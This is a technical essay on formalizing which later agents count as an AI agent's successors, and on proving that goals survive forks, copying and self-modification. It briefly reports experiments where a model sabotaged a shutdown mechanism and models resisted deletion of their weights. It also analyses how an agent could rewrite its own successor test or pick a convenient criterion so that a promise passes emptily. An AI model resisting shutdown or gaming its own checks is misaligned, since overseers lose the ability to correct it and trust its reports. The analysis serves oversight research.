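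So a promise by one named agent can stay within a decidable language. This approach stops working for general statements that compare two agents across time. We could add a second set of marks for another named agent and say that the two agents' lines will merge. But "any two agents whose lines will ever merge have the same owner" needs two free variables after ◇, and we cannot add marks for every pair.

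Wolter and Zakharyaschev proved in *Axiomatizing the monodic fragment of first-order temporal logic* (2002) that the monodic fragment has no complete list of axioms once identity is added. Degtyarev and colleagues report that this happens even with only two variables and one-place predicates. Guarded formulas are an exception. Hodkinson's *Monodic packed fragment with equality is decidable* (2002) allows identity in a similar language, and the result also covers past operators, so the language could express a condition such as "has been approved".

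Descriptions and counting also make requirements harder to check automatically. Artale and colleagues note that even with a single variable, temporal logic over an infinite future becomes undecidable if a term such as "my current version" can refer to different things at different times. Counting also makes it undecidable, and *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (2014) shows that counting to two is enough over most linear timelines. A requirement such as "at most one version runs at a time" therefore falls outside the languages for which an algorithm is guaranteed to give an answer. For finite runs with growing domains, the problem becomes decidable again, but its worst-case complexity grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

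## Deciding what makes a later agent a successor

The operators □ and ■ follow whatever successor links the model contains. Adding a link from a to h, or removing the one from b to d, can change a formula's truth value. Whoever builds the model therefore needs a reason for including some links and not others.

A later agent might be a successor because it runs on the earlier agent's stored state or code, because the earlier agent built it, because the two have similar goals and beliefs, or because somebody with the authority to do so has named it the successor.

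### The history with one fork and one merge under each criterion

As before, □K(a) means that at every time at least one successor of a has the goal, and ■K(a) means that at every time all of them do. The table evaluates both formulas at t0. For designation, the authority is assumed to name b at t1 and e at t3, and the table covers both possible choices at t2.

| What makes a successor | Successors at t1 | At t2 | From t3 | ■K(a) | □K(a) |
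|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored state or code | b | c, d | e | false, because of d at t2 | true |
| Stored state, or built by the agent | b, h | c, d, h | e, h | false, because of h at t1 | true |
| The same goal | b | c | e | true | true |
| Designation, with d named at t2 | b | d | e | false, because of d at t2 | false, because of d at t2 |
| Designation, with c named at t2 | b | c | e | true | true |

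If only agents built from scratch counted, h would be a's only successor, and both claims would fail at t1.

Adding links to a model can make ■K(a) false but never true, and □K(a) true but never false. So an agent that chooses its own criterion can make "every successor" easier to satisfy by choosing a narrow one, and "at least one successor" easier to satisfy by choosing a broad one. For example, if b had lost the goal and h had it, a could make □K(a) true by counting h as a successor.

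### Continuity of stored state or code

This criterion gives the links used so far. It works well when a copy inherits everything, but copies of AI agents often inherit only part of the original. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that someone copying an agent based on a language model has to decide whether to copy only the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's output), or also the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. They ask what to say if two copies share different parts of the original's psychology.

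Suppose an operator loads a's memory into a different language model on one server and runs a's old model with an empty memory on another. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, would look for a on the first server. They define a persistent agent as a combination of three things:

- an identity record, which includes its name, relationships and values;
- its private memory, including unfinished work;
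- its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies.

They consider the language model, the software that runs it and the server replaceable. They moved one installed agent between two computers, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from one chat service to another. The agent's identity record, memory, body and 22 past task numbers survived the moves.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026), which surveys theories of what an AI self is, describes a view with the opposite result, in which an agent is a "virtual instance" held together by information that the model's attention mechanism carries forward through a conversation. Under this view, changing the model ends the instance, even if the user sees the conversation continue.

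A guarantee about an agent's goals depends on where those goals are stored. If training put a goal into the weights, changing the model could remove it even if the memory and body stay the same. Zhao and Zhao accept that different models may behave differently with the same memory and body, and they do not claim to have shown that behaviour survives a move. An operator who wants a guarantee about every successor can count the agents on both servers as successors instead of choosing between them, because adding successors can only make that guarantee stronger.

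### Having been built by the agent

The argument for counting h as a successor is that a is responsible for its existence. If a could avoid its promise by writing a new program instead of copying itself, the promise would give little protection.

Building is harder to define. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service that runs on another company's model. A group of small open-source agents examines the router, consults a crowd-sourced mapping service and passes data back to the other agents. Months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. An agent with an unfamiliar build number approved the connection, and nobody admits to starting it.

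The original agent, a, clearly built its seventeen copies. Whether it also built h, the agent with the unfamiliar number, depends on how much help from others the criterion allows. If the criterion requires an agent to write or start the new program itself, a can escape responsibility for h by asking another company's agent to create it. If the criterion requires only that the new program would not be running without something a did, it covers too much, because it also includes any software the FBI starts to investigate.

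One compromise is to count as successors the agents that a starts or asks somebody to start, and then apply the same rule to those agents. This excludes the investigators' software. It still includes a three-line script that deletes old files, which has no goals and so isn't K. A promise using this criterion therefore needs a definition of which programs count as agents.

Building cannot replace continuity of state as a criterion. If an operator installs an upgrade without any help from a, the upgraded agent runs from a's state even though a did not build it. A promise meant to cover everything that comes from a therefore needs both criteria, joined by "or".

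### Similarity of goals and beliefs

Arbel and colleagues count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires that work together to produce action. They count a group of programs as one agent if it behaves as if it were pursuing a single set of goals, whether or not it is conscious.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that a system of penalties works only if its way of counting agents follows their goals. They defend this with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame whenever either does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty keeps doing wrong, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

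#### Why a goal-based criterion makes the promise circular

What makes this criterion useful for penalties makes it useless for a promise to keep a goal. If S(x, a), "x is a successor of a", requires K(x), then

□∀x(S(x, a) → K(x))

is true in every model, whatever a does. When d loses the goal, it simply stops being a successor. The closest-continuer rule had a milder form of this problem when closeness depended partly on goals.

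The some-successor claim is not trivially true under this criterion, because □K(a) is false if at some time no agent with the goal remains. But it means only that at every time some agent has the goal.

We could try to avoid the circularity by leaving the goal in question out of the comparison, so that d counts as a successor if its other beliefs and desires resemble b's. This helps, but losing a goal usually changes an agent's plans and smaller desires too, so d might still fail the comparison because of the change that the promise was supposed to rule out. The more weight the comparison gives to traits that depend on the goal, the closer it comes to the circular version.

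One theory in *This Is So Claude!* has a similar problem. It treats AI systems as artifacts whose identity over time depends on how trustworthy they are in various contexts, not on what they are physically made of. A system that became less trustworthy would then be a different artifact, so "this system will remain trustworthy" could hardly be false.

#### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Arbel and colleagues call a goal *indexical* if an agent regards it as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Most people's goal of climbing a particular mountain is indexical. Two agents can share an indexical goal and still want different outcomes. If agent a wants to be the one who helps a certain user, its exact copy will also want to be the one who helps that user, and the two may compete.

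Whether the copy has kept a's goal depends on how we define K. If the goal is "a helps the user", the copy has lost it, but if the goal is "whoever has this goal helps the user personally", the copy has kept it. Comparing stored text would not reveal the difference, because both agents' files could contain the sentence "I want to help the user."

Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. At least among models that had already resisted shutdown, resistance increased when the prompt said that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but the new wording also made shutdown sound more final, which might have been enough to change the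 models' behaviour.

#### What identity tests measure

In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) propose a way to measure similarity over time. They define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values throughout a period. They assume that being within this distance is an equivalence relation, but this can fail when attributes drift gradually.

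They use five scores between 0 and 1. In the first experiments, a language model received a description of an agent and then took part in simulated conversations. Every score they report for these experiments is exactly 0 or 1.

| Score | What it measures | Experiments with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | how often the agent describes itself as its instructions specify when restarted | 0 of 5 |
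| Continuity | how often it correctly uses information from earlier in a session | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | how often its answers to reworded questions agree | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | how similar its self-descriptions are from one session to the next | 3 of 5 |
| Recovery | how far corrections bring it back after a disturbance | 1 of 5 |

A less strict matching rule might have given higher scores than the zeros in the first row, so Perrier and Bennett do not conclude from them that the agent had no identity. They also tested planning, using the small model GPT-4o-mini to write the agent's profile, play the agent and grade the plans. In one experiment, persistence was perfect with and without an added memory system, but the plans were better without the memory system, so a high identity score did not guarantee similar behaviour.

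An agent that is steadily abandoning its goal can get a high persistence score if the test runs for long enough, because the score divides the change between neighbouring sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. Suppose an agent's self-description moves the same distance in the same direction each time. Over eleven sessions, each step is a tenth of the largest difference, so the score is about 0.9. Over two sessions, the only step is the largest difference, so the score is close to 0. The length of the steps makes almost no difference to either score.

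*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies another problem with testing attributes separately. An agent might state its name in one turn, its role in another and its goals in a third without all three ever being active at once. In temporal logic, ◇φ ∧ ◇ψ does not imply ◇(φ ∧ ψ), and the paper proves a version of this for limited periods. This matters because an agent that can recite its constraints when asked may still act at a moment when they have no influence on it.

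The same error can occur at a single time when an agent forks. If c keeps only the goal and d keeps only the memory, some successor has the goal and some successor has the memory, but no successor has both. If c and d gave identical answers, we could not use any of the five scores to decide which of them should continue b's work.

### Designation by an authority

Zhao and Zhao answer that question with a rule about authority. If somebody copies an agent's files onto two servers, both copies have the same name, identifier and memories, and may give the same answers about themselves. But they cannot both safely act as the one agent entitled to continue, because they might, for example, send the same message twice. Since nothing in the files distinguishes the copies, Zhao and Zhao require a separate record of which one has permission to continue.

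In their procedure, an agent moves to a new server as follows:

1. The old copy stops taking on work, and a counter that identifies the current authority goes up.
2. The system saves the agent's memory, unfinished tasks and version numbers.
3. It checks the saved data and whether the new server has the necessary capabilities.
4. It connects the new model, tools and accounts, and loads the data.
5. After further checks, the new copy takes over the authority and resumes the same tasks.

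From then on, the system rejects work submitted under an old counter value. Zhao and Zhao tested this in five supervised round trips between Codex and another AI system, Muse, and all five succeeded on the first attempt. In a separate test, they killed a worker process before it could reply. A new worker finished the task, and the system rejected a reply submitted under the earlier attempt's number. The tasks were small sums with known answers, so the tests mainly show that the record-keeping works.

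This criterion isn't circular, because an authorized update can change the values in an agent's identity record while the agent still belongs to the same line. "Every authorized successor will keep the goal" can therefore be false, so promising it is a meaningful commitment.

If the authority names c at t2 but d keeps running with working passwords, both claims about a are true, even though d descends from a and lacks the goal. Zhao and Zhao exclude such detached copies from their guarantees, because stopping them would require outside services to cancel the passwords or check the authority record. Designation works well for deciding which agent may finish a task or spend money, but it is a poor guide to which agents an operator should worry about.

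If a itself is the authority and can wait to see which copy keeps the goal, it can name that copy as its successor and make its promise true afterwards. To prevent this, either a must name its successor before the copies start to differ, or someone else must choose the successor.

Zhao and Zhao leave open how to merge memories that have diverged, so the authority has to decide whether e continues the line at t3.

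#### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form of designation, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. An agent could act for the A-corp only with a digital certificate, and the agent in charge could pass limited permissions on to others. The A-corp could own property and be sued, and it would remain the same legal entity even if every agent in it were replaced.

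The certificate does not require an agent to have any particular goal, but Arbel and colleagues predict that goals will converge. Agents need computing power and money to achieve almost anything, so an agent that controls an A-corp will share control only with agents whose goals it trusts. They expect A-corps that choose badly to lose their resources and disappear.

This is a prediction, not a definition, so it avoids the circularity, but it is weaker than a guarantee. Arbel and colleagues expect some managers to make mistakes, and competition removes a badly run A-corp only after the mistakes have happened. An agent like d could hold a certificate for some time before competition removed the A-corp.

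### When an agent can rewrite its own test

Suppose b has code that tests whether a later agent counts as its successor. At first, the test accepts only agents with the goal. Before forking, b rewrites the test to accept anything that has b's memory. The test then accepts d, and the log records a successful check at every step.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that agents of this kind have no identity over time except relative to something that an outsider chooses to hold fixed. He represents each possible state of a system by a vector, and a group of versions running in parallel by a weighted sum of such vectors. Three operators act on them:

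- the *update* operator U takes the system from one state to a later one;
- the *discrimination* operator D represents the tests by which the system tells its features apart;
- the *self-representation* operator R turns a state into the system's description of itself.

A criterion of identity is a *projector* Π, which keeps the part of a state that counts as the agent and removes the rest. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. An update U preserves the criterion if it *commutes* with Π, meaning that UΠ = ΠU. The operator on the right acts first, so UΠ means "apply Π, then update".

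#### An example with 2×2 matrices

Suppose a system has only two states, "accepted" and "rejected", represented by columns with the entries 1, 0 and 0, 1. The test is the matrix Π = (1 0; 0 0), where the semicolon separates the rows. It leaves an accepted agent unchanged and turns a rejected one into zero.

| Update | U | UΠ | ΠU | Do they commute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the weight of rejected versions | (1 0; 0 ½) | (1 0; 0 0) | (1 0; 0 0) | yes |
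| Swap the two states | (0 1; 1 0) | (0 0; 1 0) | (0 1; 0 0) | no |
| Repair: make every version accepted | (1 1; 0 0) | (1 0; 0 0) | (1 1; 0 0) | no |

The swap fails when we start with an accepted agent. If we test first, the agent passes, and the update then makes it rejected. If we update first, the agent is already rejected when we test it, so nothing remains.

#### The theorem

Perrier assumes that the system describes itself by means of its own tests. Formally, R is a combination of D and operators that commute with U, made by adding, multiplying and scaling them. The theorem states that there are then operators A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and so on such that

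UR − RU = A₁(UD − DU)B₁ + A₂(UD − DU)B₂ + …

Every term on the right contains UD − DU. So if the update does not commute with the tests, it does not commute with the self-description either, unless the terms happen to vanish or cancel out. The proof applies a product rule repeatedly:

U(XY) − (XY)U = (UX − XU)Y + X(UY − YU)

For R = D², this gives (UD − DU)D + D(UD − DU). The two terms can cancel. For example, if D is the swap, D² is the identity matrix, which commutes with every update even though D does not.

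Perrier also proves that any projector that commutes with U and D commutes with UD − DU. He calls an agent's identity *unconditional* if U, D and R all commute with some projector other than the trivial ones that keep everything or nothing. Otherwise its identity is *supplemental*, a term he takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and depends on an outside decision about which operators to treat as fixed. He concludes that a system able to alter its own discrimination tests has only supplemental identity.

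The two-state system illustrates this if U is the swap and both D and R are the test (1 0; 0 0). A matrix that commutes with the test has zeros off the diagonal. If it also commutes with the swap, its two diagonal entries are equal. The only projectors of this form are zero and the identity.

### How much the algebra shows about real systems

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about identity does not follow from it. If the system also has a serial number, 1 or 2, that no update changes, it has four states. The update still swaps "accepted" and "rejected", and the test still checks for "accepted", so the two still do not commute. But the projector onto the states with serial number 1 commutes with all three operators, so the system has unconditional identity by Perrier's definition.

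Perrier could reply that the serial number is fixed from outside, so the modification is not fully self-directed. That is reasonable, but then his conclusion is only that an agent's identity stays fixed if something relevant to it stays fixed, which we could accept without the algebra.

It is also doubtful whether UD ≠ DU represents an agent rewriting its tests. In the two-state example, the operators fail to commute because the update changes what the test is applied to, not because anyone edits the test. The same would happen if an auditor applied a fixed test to an agent whose features change. Conversely, an agent might rewrite its test as faster code that gives the same verdicts, and the operators could still commute.

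Commuting is also stricter than goal preservation requires. Let "accepted" mean that the agent has the goal. The repair in the table never takes the goal away from an agent that has it, and fails to commute only because it also gives the goal to agents that lacked it. Goal preservation requires only that ΠUΠ = UΠ, meaning that whatever passes the test before the update also passes it afterwards. The repair satisfies this condition, but the swap does not.

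Perrier compares self-modifying agents to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). In his account, the paradox's trouble arises when the operator that picks out what "this" refers to commutes with the projector for the sentence itself. For self-modifying agents, he derives trouble from operators that do *not* commute. He says the pattern is the same, but the theorem does not show that anything in the agent collapses as the sentence does. A self-description that differs after an update may accurately describe an agent that has changed.

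His remark about forks and merges is more useful. He argues that several updates can satisfy the same criterion, so the system's own operators do not determine which descendant is the successor, and an outside rule is needed to pick one. This is right if there can be only one successor. If a successor relation may link b to both c and d, nobody has to pick between them at the fork, although somebody still has to choose the relation.

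Perrier does not claim that his argument covers every system. For example, it excludes agents whose self-descriptions refer to their features by a fixed external convention. He also observes that version control, deployment records and cryptographic checks give ordinary software an identity from outside.

The original test should stay where the agent cannot change it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) similarly suggests enforcing important safety rules through a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, because it may be impossible to prove that the agent will never choose a harmful action. In a specification, K and S can have fixed meanings from t0 onwards, so nothing b does to its own code changes whether d satisfies them. The test must still be able to detect the loss of the goal, and protecting it does not make it more accurate.

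### Whether there is a fact to discover

Arbel and colleagues think there is a fact about which programs belong together, at least for the purpose of incentives. Programs either behave as if they were pursuing the same goals or they don't, and a legal system that groups them wrongly will fail to deter them. They admit that this may be hard to determine, because two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals. The A-corp is meant to work without settling the philosophical question.

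Supporters of the virtual-instance view look for the facts inside the model. *This Is So Claude!* is sceptical of such research, arguing that finding an internal pattern that controls a trait such as flattery does not show where one AI mind ends and another begins.

Zhao and Zhao use "identity" only for a functional role and make no claim about personhood. Foster lists questions such as which of two copies is the original, and says they become practical when agents persist, move and replicate, because accountability and trust depend on the answers. This fits well with Parfit's view that we can leave the question of identity open and still know everything that matters about a case.

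Whether d runs from b's state, whether a built h and whether d has the goal are matters of fact, even if they are sometimes vague or hard to check. Whoever writes a promise about successors has to choose which of these facts should make something a successor, and the right choice depends on what the promise is for. One specification can use designation to decide who may spend money, and stored state or who built an agent to decide which agents must have the goal.

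#### What an agent may stipulate

Developers can influence what a model takes itself to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with different things, such as their weights, a single running instance, their memory, their lineage or their goal. Another version learned that it was its weights together with its tools, access and memory, and that it would end only when no copy of those weights remained.

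Models trained on this definition rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 per cent of responses, depending on the underlying model. In four of the five models, this was less often than the version trained to identify with its weights alone, and close to the rate without such training. A model that had fully adopted the definition would presumably have resisted deletion as strongly as the version that identified only with its weights. The paper suggests that the weights had become only one component of the self among several. So the wording of a self-definition does not reliably predict behaviour.

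Even a perfectly trained self-concept would not settle what a promise covers. If a sincerely regards only c as its continuation, d still runs from a's state and still lacks the goal. An agent may say which relation its promise is about, much as the parties to a contract may define their terms, but a few conditions seem reasonable:

- It has to choose the relation before making the promise, and it may not change it afterwards.
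- The relation must not require the goal that the agent promises to preserve.
- Someone else must be able to check who the successors are, using records that the agent cannot alter.

An agent could satisfy all three conditions with a relation that covers only its copies on one server, and then run others elsewhere. The operator who relies on the promise should therefore have the final say about how far it extends. If she is worried about anything that agent a might leave behind, she should insist on a relation based on stored state or building, applied in chains. If a wants to exclude h, it can ask for an exception in the text of the promise, and she can decide whether to accept it before a builds anything.

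## Checking published models of self-modifying agents

An operator who relies on a published proof that agents keep their goals also relies on the proof's modeling choices. To find them, she can check what the quantifier over successors ranges over, what counts as a successor, whether the model allows forks and merges, and whether one branch or all of them must comply. The models below are rarely described in these terms, so she has to work out most of the answers from their formulas.

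### Agents that act only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, study agents that reason in a formal theory T. T must be at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Let G mean "the goal is achieved" and Do(p) mean "action p happens". Apart from doing nothing, an agent may carry out p only if it has a proof in T of

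Do(p) → G

Building a successor is an action too. In the history with one fork and one merge, a may build b only if it can prove that this achieves the goal. By inspecting b's code, a can establish that b follows the same rule. With Prov(φ) for "T proves φ", this means that for every action q open to b,

Do(q) → Prov(Do(q) → G)

To conclude that b's actions achieve the goal, a also needs

Prov(Do(q) → G) → (Do(q) → G)

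That is, if T proves that q achieves the goal, then q does achieve it. Agent a could avoid this step by working out b's actions in advance and checking each one, but then b could never find a plan that a had not already found. Demski and colleagues adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean Principle*, which requires such results to allow for successors whose actions the earlier agent cannot predict.

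Löb's theorem blocks the step. It states that T can prove Prov(φ) → φ only if T already proves φ. To see why, suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ. By a standard construction there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "Prov(L) → φ". T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (Prov(L) → φ). This is half of the equivalence.
2. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)). T can prove that it proves line 1, and provability carries over from premises to conclusions.
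3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). If T proves something, T can prove that it does.
4. Prov(L) → Prov(φ), from lines 2 and 3.
5. Prov(L) → φ, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. L, from line 5 and the other half of the equivalence.
7. Prov(L), because T has just proved L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Let φ be Do(q) → G. If T proved the step that a needs for every action q, it would also prove Do(q) → G for every q, so every action would pass b's test.

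One solution is for a to use a stronger theory than b, with an added axiom that T's proofs are reliable. But then b's successor needs a weaker theory than b's, and so on, and any such descending series ends after finitely many generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the descent. In one, the theory contains an unspecified number k, and if a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1. They did not present this as a plausible way for a real agent to reason.

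The obstacle arises even with a single successor in a single line, so no choice of domain or successor relation removes it. It also concerns only what agent a can prove. The formula ■K(a), "every successor of a always has the goal", may be true in a model even if a cannot prove it.

### Successors as numbers

T has to encode its own proofs as numbers, and it can encode programs in the same way. If it does, the quantifier over successors ranges over the natural numbers at every time. The number for b is already in the domain at t0, and b's program starts running at t1. This is a constant domain with an existence predicate, where E(x) means "x is running". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's formulas fit this reading because they mark separately whether an action is carried out, so they can describe an agent that nobody has built.

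This settles what the quantifier ranges over but helps much less with copies. If somebody starts program 57 on two servers, the domain still contains only one item for it, and "57 is running" is true whether one copy is running or many.

Suppose c and d run the same code with different memories. If a number encodes only the code, c and d are one item, and the model cannot express that c has the goal and d lacks it. If the number also encodes memory, c and d are different items, but an agent that merely learns something becomes a different item at the next step, so we need a successor relation even for an agent that nobody copies or upgrades. Encoding a program together with a process identifier distinguishes the copies, but arithmetic does not determine which process continues which.

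### Dai's acceptance rule

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to asking a program X whether it would like some chocolate and whether, given the source code of a program Y, it accepts Y as its successor. X is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those programs accept does too, and so on. X can look up whether PA proves a given statement.

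A program that always says yes to chocolate wins if it accepts no programs or only exact copies of itself, but neither rule allows any improvement. A program that accepts Y when PA proves that Y is a winner also wins, but it cannot accept itself, for the same reason that a could not trust b.

Under a more tempting rule, X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This rule makes X accept every program. Call the quoted statement φ. If PA proves φ, then X accepts Y, and φ follows from the definition of a winner. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves Prov(φ) → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, whatever Y is.

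The post attributes a better rule to Wei Dai, who proposed it by email. X always says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y if and only if PA proves both of these:

- Y always says yes to chocolate;
- Y accepts only programs that X accepts.

X accepts itself under this rule, because it says yes by construction and trivially accepts only what it accepts. It is also a winner, provided everything PA proves is true. If X accepts Y, then Y says yes and accepts only what X accepts. So if Y accepts Z, X accepts Z too, and the same is true of Z. The argument repeats for every later generation. We assume that what PA proves is true, but X never has to prove this. X only has to check that the set of acceptable programs does not grow.

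The post's own rule accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Saying no to chocolate loses in one step, and accepting a program that says no loses in two. The post mentions a program that this rule accepts and Dai's rule refuses, but leaves finding it to the reader.

Dai's rule allows forks, since X may accept any number of programs, but all of them must comply. It also allows merges, in the sense that two programs may accept the same third one. These forks and merges concern only acceptance, and the toy model contains no running programs.

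### Agents that their environment computes

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments. It stands outside its environment, so nothing that happens there can alter its program. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this protection in two stages. At first, the agent's program proposes its own replacement and the environment decides which program actually comes next. Then the environment takes over the agent's computation as well, and what remains is a sequence π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, the contents of one part of the environment at successive times. Its value is

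V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible πₜ. ρ gives the probability of each one, u the utility of the history so far, and γₜ the weight of time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. After π₁ is chosen, the environment determines everything.

In this formula πₜ is whatever occupies the part of the environment that u evaluates, and Orseau and Ring compare it to a window. They give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as some pattern in it, its "heart", survives, even if the heart drifts away from the original cells.

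If the heart split in two, u could be 1 while at least one heart survives, or only while both do. These are the some-successor and all-successors readings, and in this model, whoever writes u chooses between them. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, with π₁, u and γ as possible answers.

They also note that the best π₁ need not represent u. So if K(x) requires x to contain the goal, an agent could be optimal for the goal without satisfying K. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say the model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. For successors, too, the model can express almost any answer to the four questions but gives no basis for choosing one.

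### Copying agents between slots

Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, models copying explicitly. There is an unlimited supply of numbered slots, such as computers or robot bodies. Each is empty or contains one agent, and only finitely many are occupied at any time. Every step has three parts:

1. Each agent chooses an action and may rewrite its own memory.
2. The environment copies agents from slot to slot and empties every slot that receives no copy. An agent that stays where it is counts as copied to its own slot.
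3. Each agent receives an observation, which contains its reward.

The supply of slots resembles Platzer's supply of unused cars, with "occupied" as the existence predicate. But a slot is only a place, and may contain unrelated agents at different times. The record of copying links agents over time. It works like the successor links in Gadducci and colleagues' logic, except that a slot can receive its contents from only one other slot. The model therefore allows forks but no merges. In our history, e could be a copy of c or of d, but not of both.

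Two other features of the history do not fit either. A new agent starts with exactly the memory of the agent it came from, so a cannot write h from scratch and start it alongside b. And if having the goal depends only on memory, d cannot lack the goal from the moment of copying while c has it; d could lose it only later, after an observation that c did not receive.

#### Whose rewards count

An ordinary reward-maximizing agent tries to maximize its own future rewards. Orseau points out that once the environment can copy an agent, there is no single obvious definition of "its own". He lists many candidates, including the rewards of all its copies, of its first copy only, of whoever occupies slot 1, and of every agent with the same history, related or not. He develops two main types. A *slot-centred* agent counts only the rewards in one slot. A *copy-centred* agent averages over its copies.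 If there are n copies, and the agent knows which slot it is in and what will happen, its value is

V = (1/n) × Σ (rⱼ + γVⱼ)

where rⱼ is the next reward of copy j, Vⱼ is the value of that copy's future, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Orseau averages because a plain sum could become infinite if copies multiplied faster than the discount shrank their rewards.

An average matches neither reading of the promise. Suppose a copy receives a reward of 1 at each step if it has the goal and 0 if it does not. A fork into one copy of each kind averages 0.5 per step, so a copy-centred agent would choose it over staying single for a reward of 0.4, knowingly creating a successor without the goal. Another candidate on Orseau's list, counting only the copies with the lowest reward, comes closest to requiring every branch to comply.

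Orseau's conference slides (2014) compare these agents in thought experiments about teleportation. In one, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or have itself copied to another slot. The copy receives R, while the original receives nothing and is deleted one step later. For a copy-centred agent that always chooses copying, V = ½(R + γV), so V = R/(2 − γ). Always staying is worth R′/(1 − γ). Copying is therefore better only if

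R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, R must be more than eleven times R′. A slot-centred agent never accepts. AIXI, which has no information about copying, accepts whenever R is greater than R′, because it never expects to be the original that the environment deletes. Only survivors have histories long enough to learn from. The same survivorship bias affects an operator who judges copying by the logs of agents that are still running.

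Another slot-centred learner does not know which slot it is in and has to learn from experience. It will keep accepting copying if somebody has forced it to accept for long enough, and it will refuse if it has never been copied. Orseau concludes that an agent's identity depends on what it predicts its future will be, and that different agents have different notions of identity. For an operator, this is the problem of an agent that chooses its own criterion, since training could change which agents it counts as its successors.

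Orseau also describes an environment in which every agent splits in two at each step, with one copy observing 0 and the other 1. He proves that for any deterministic single-agent environment, after any number of steps, exactly one slot contains a history that fits that environment. Some copy will therefore have observations that look like a won game of chess, whatever policy the agents follow, so a claim that at least one successor will observe success is worthless here.

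### Agents with no motive to modify themselves

Demski and colleagues follow Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that maximize expected utility according to *updateless decision theory* (UDT), another of Dai's proposals. Informally, such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would be in.

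An agent's policy assigns an action to each possible observation, and its memory counts as part of the observation. A self-modifying action changes what the policy assigns to other observations. In one version of UDT, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If its utility depends only on outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself, because for every policy that self-modifies, there is one that doesn't and produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single choice determines all the agent's actions and no decision-maker has to trust another.

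Their more interesting theorem concerns the version that chooses one action at a time. It states that no self-modifying action has a higher expected utility than the best action without self-modification, under five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation and does not force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying oneself is exactly as good as pretending to, if the policy already contains the response that the modification would have forced.
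- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects at least as much from "whatever response belongs to the best pair of actions" as from the best pair itself.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the best response to the other observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it need not know which action the rule selects.

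The proof replaces the self-modifying action with the pretence plus the forced response. That combination is no better than the best pair of actions. By the last three assumptions, the agent can expect as much as the best pair would give if it chooses well now and leaves the other response to its decision rule.

Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An undated working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes it. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, the same proof shows that no self-modification is better by more than ε.

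#### What the theorem takes a future self to be

According to Demski's project description *Seeking Collaborators*, researchers usually imagine the predecessor and the successor as the same agent across time. In the theorem, a future self is the same policy facing a different observation. The quantifier ranges over a fixed set of possible observations, including ones that never occur. Two copies with identical observations must act alike because they are one entry in the policy. The model can represent some forks, since copies with different observations are separate entries, but it cannot represent a merge.

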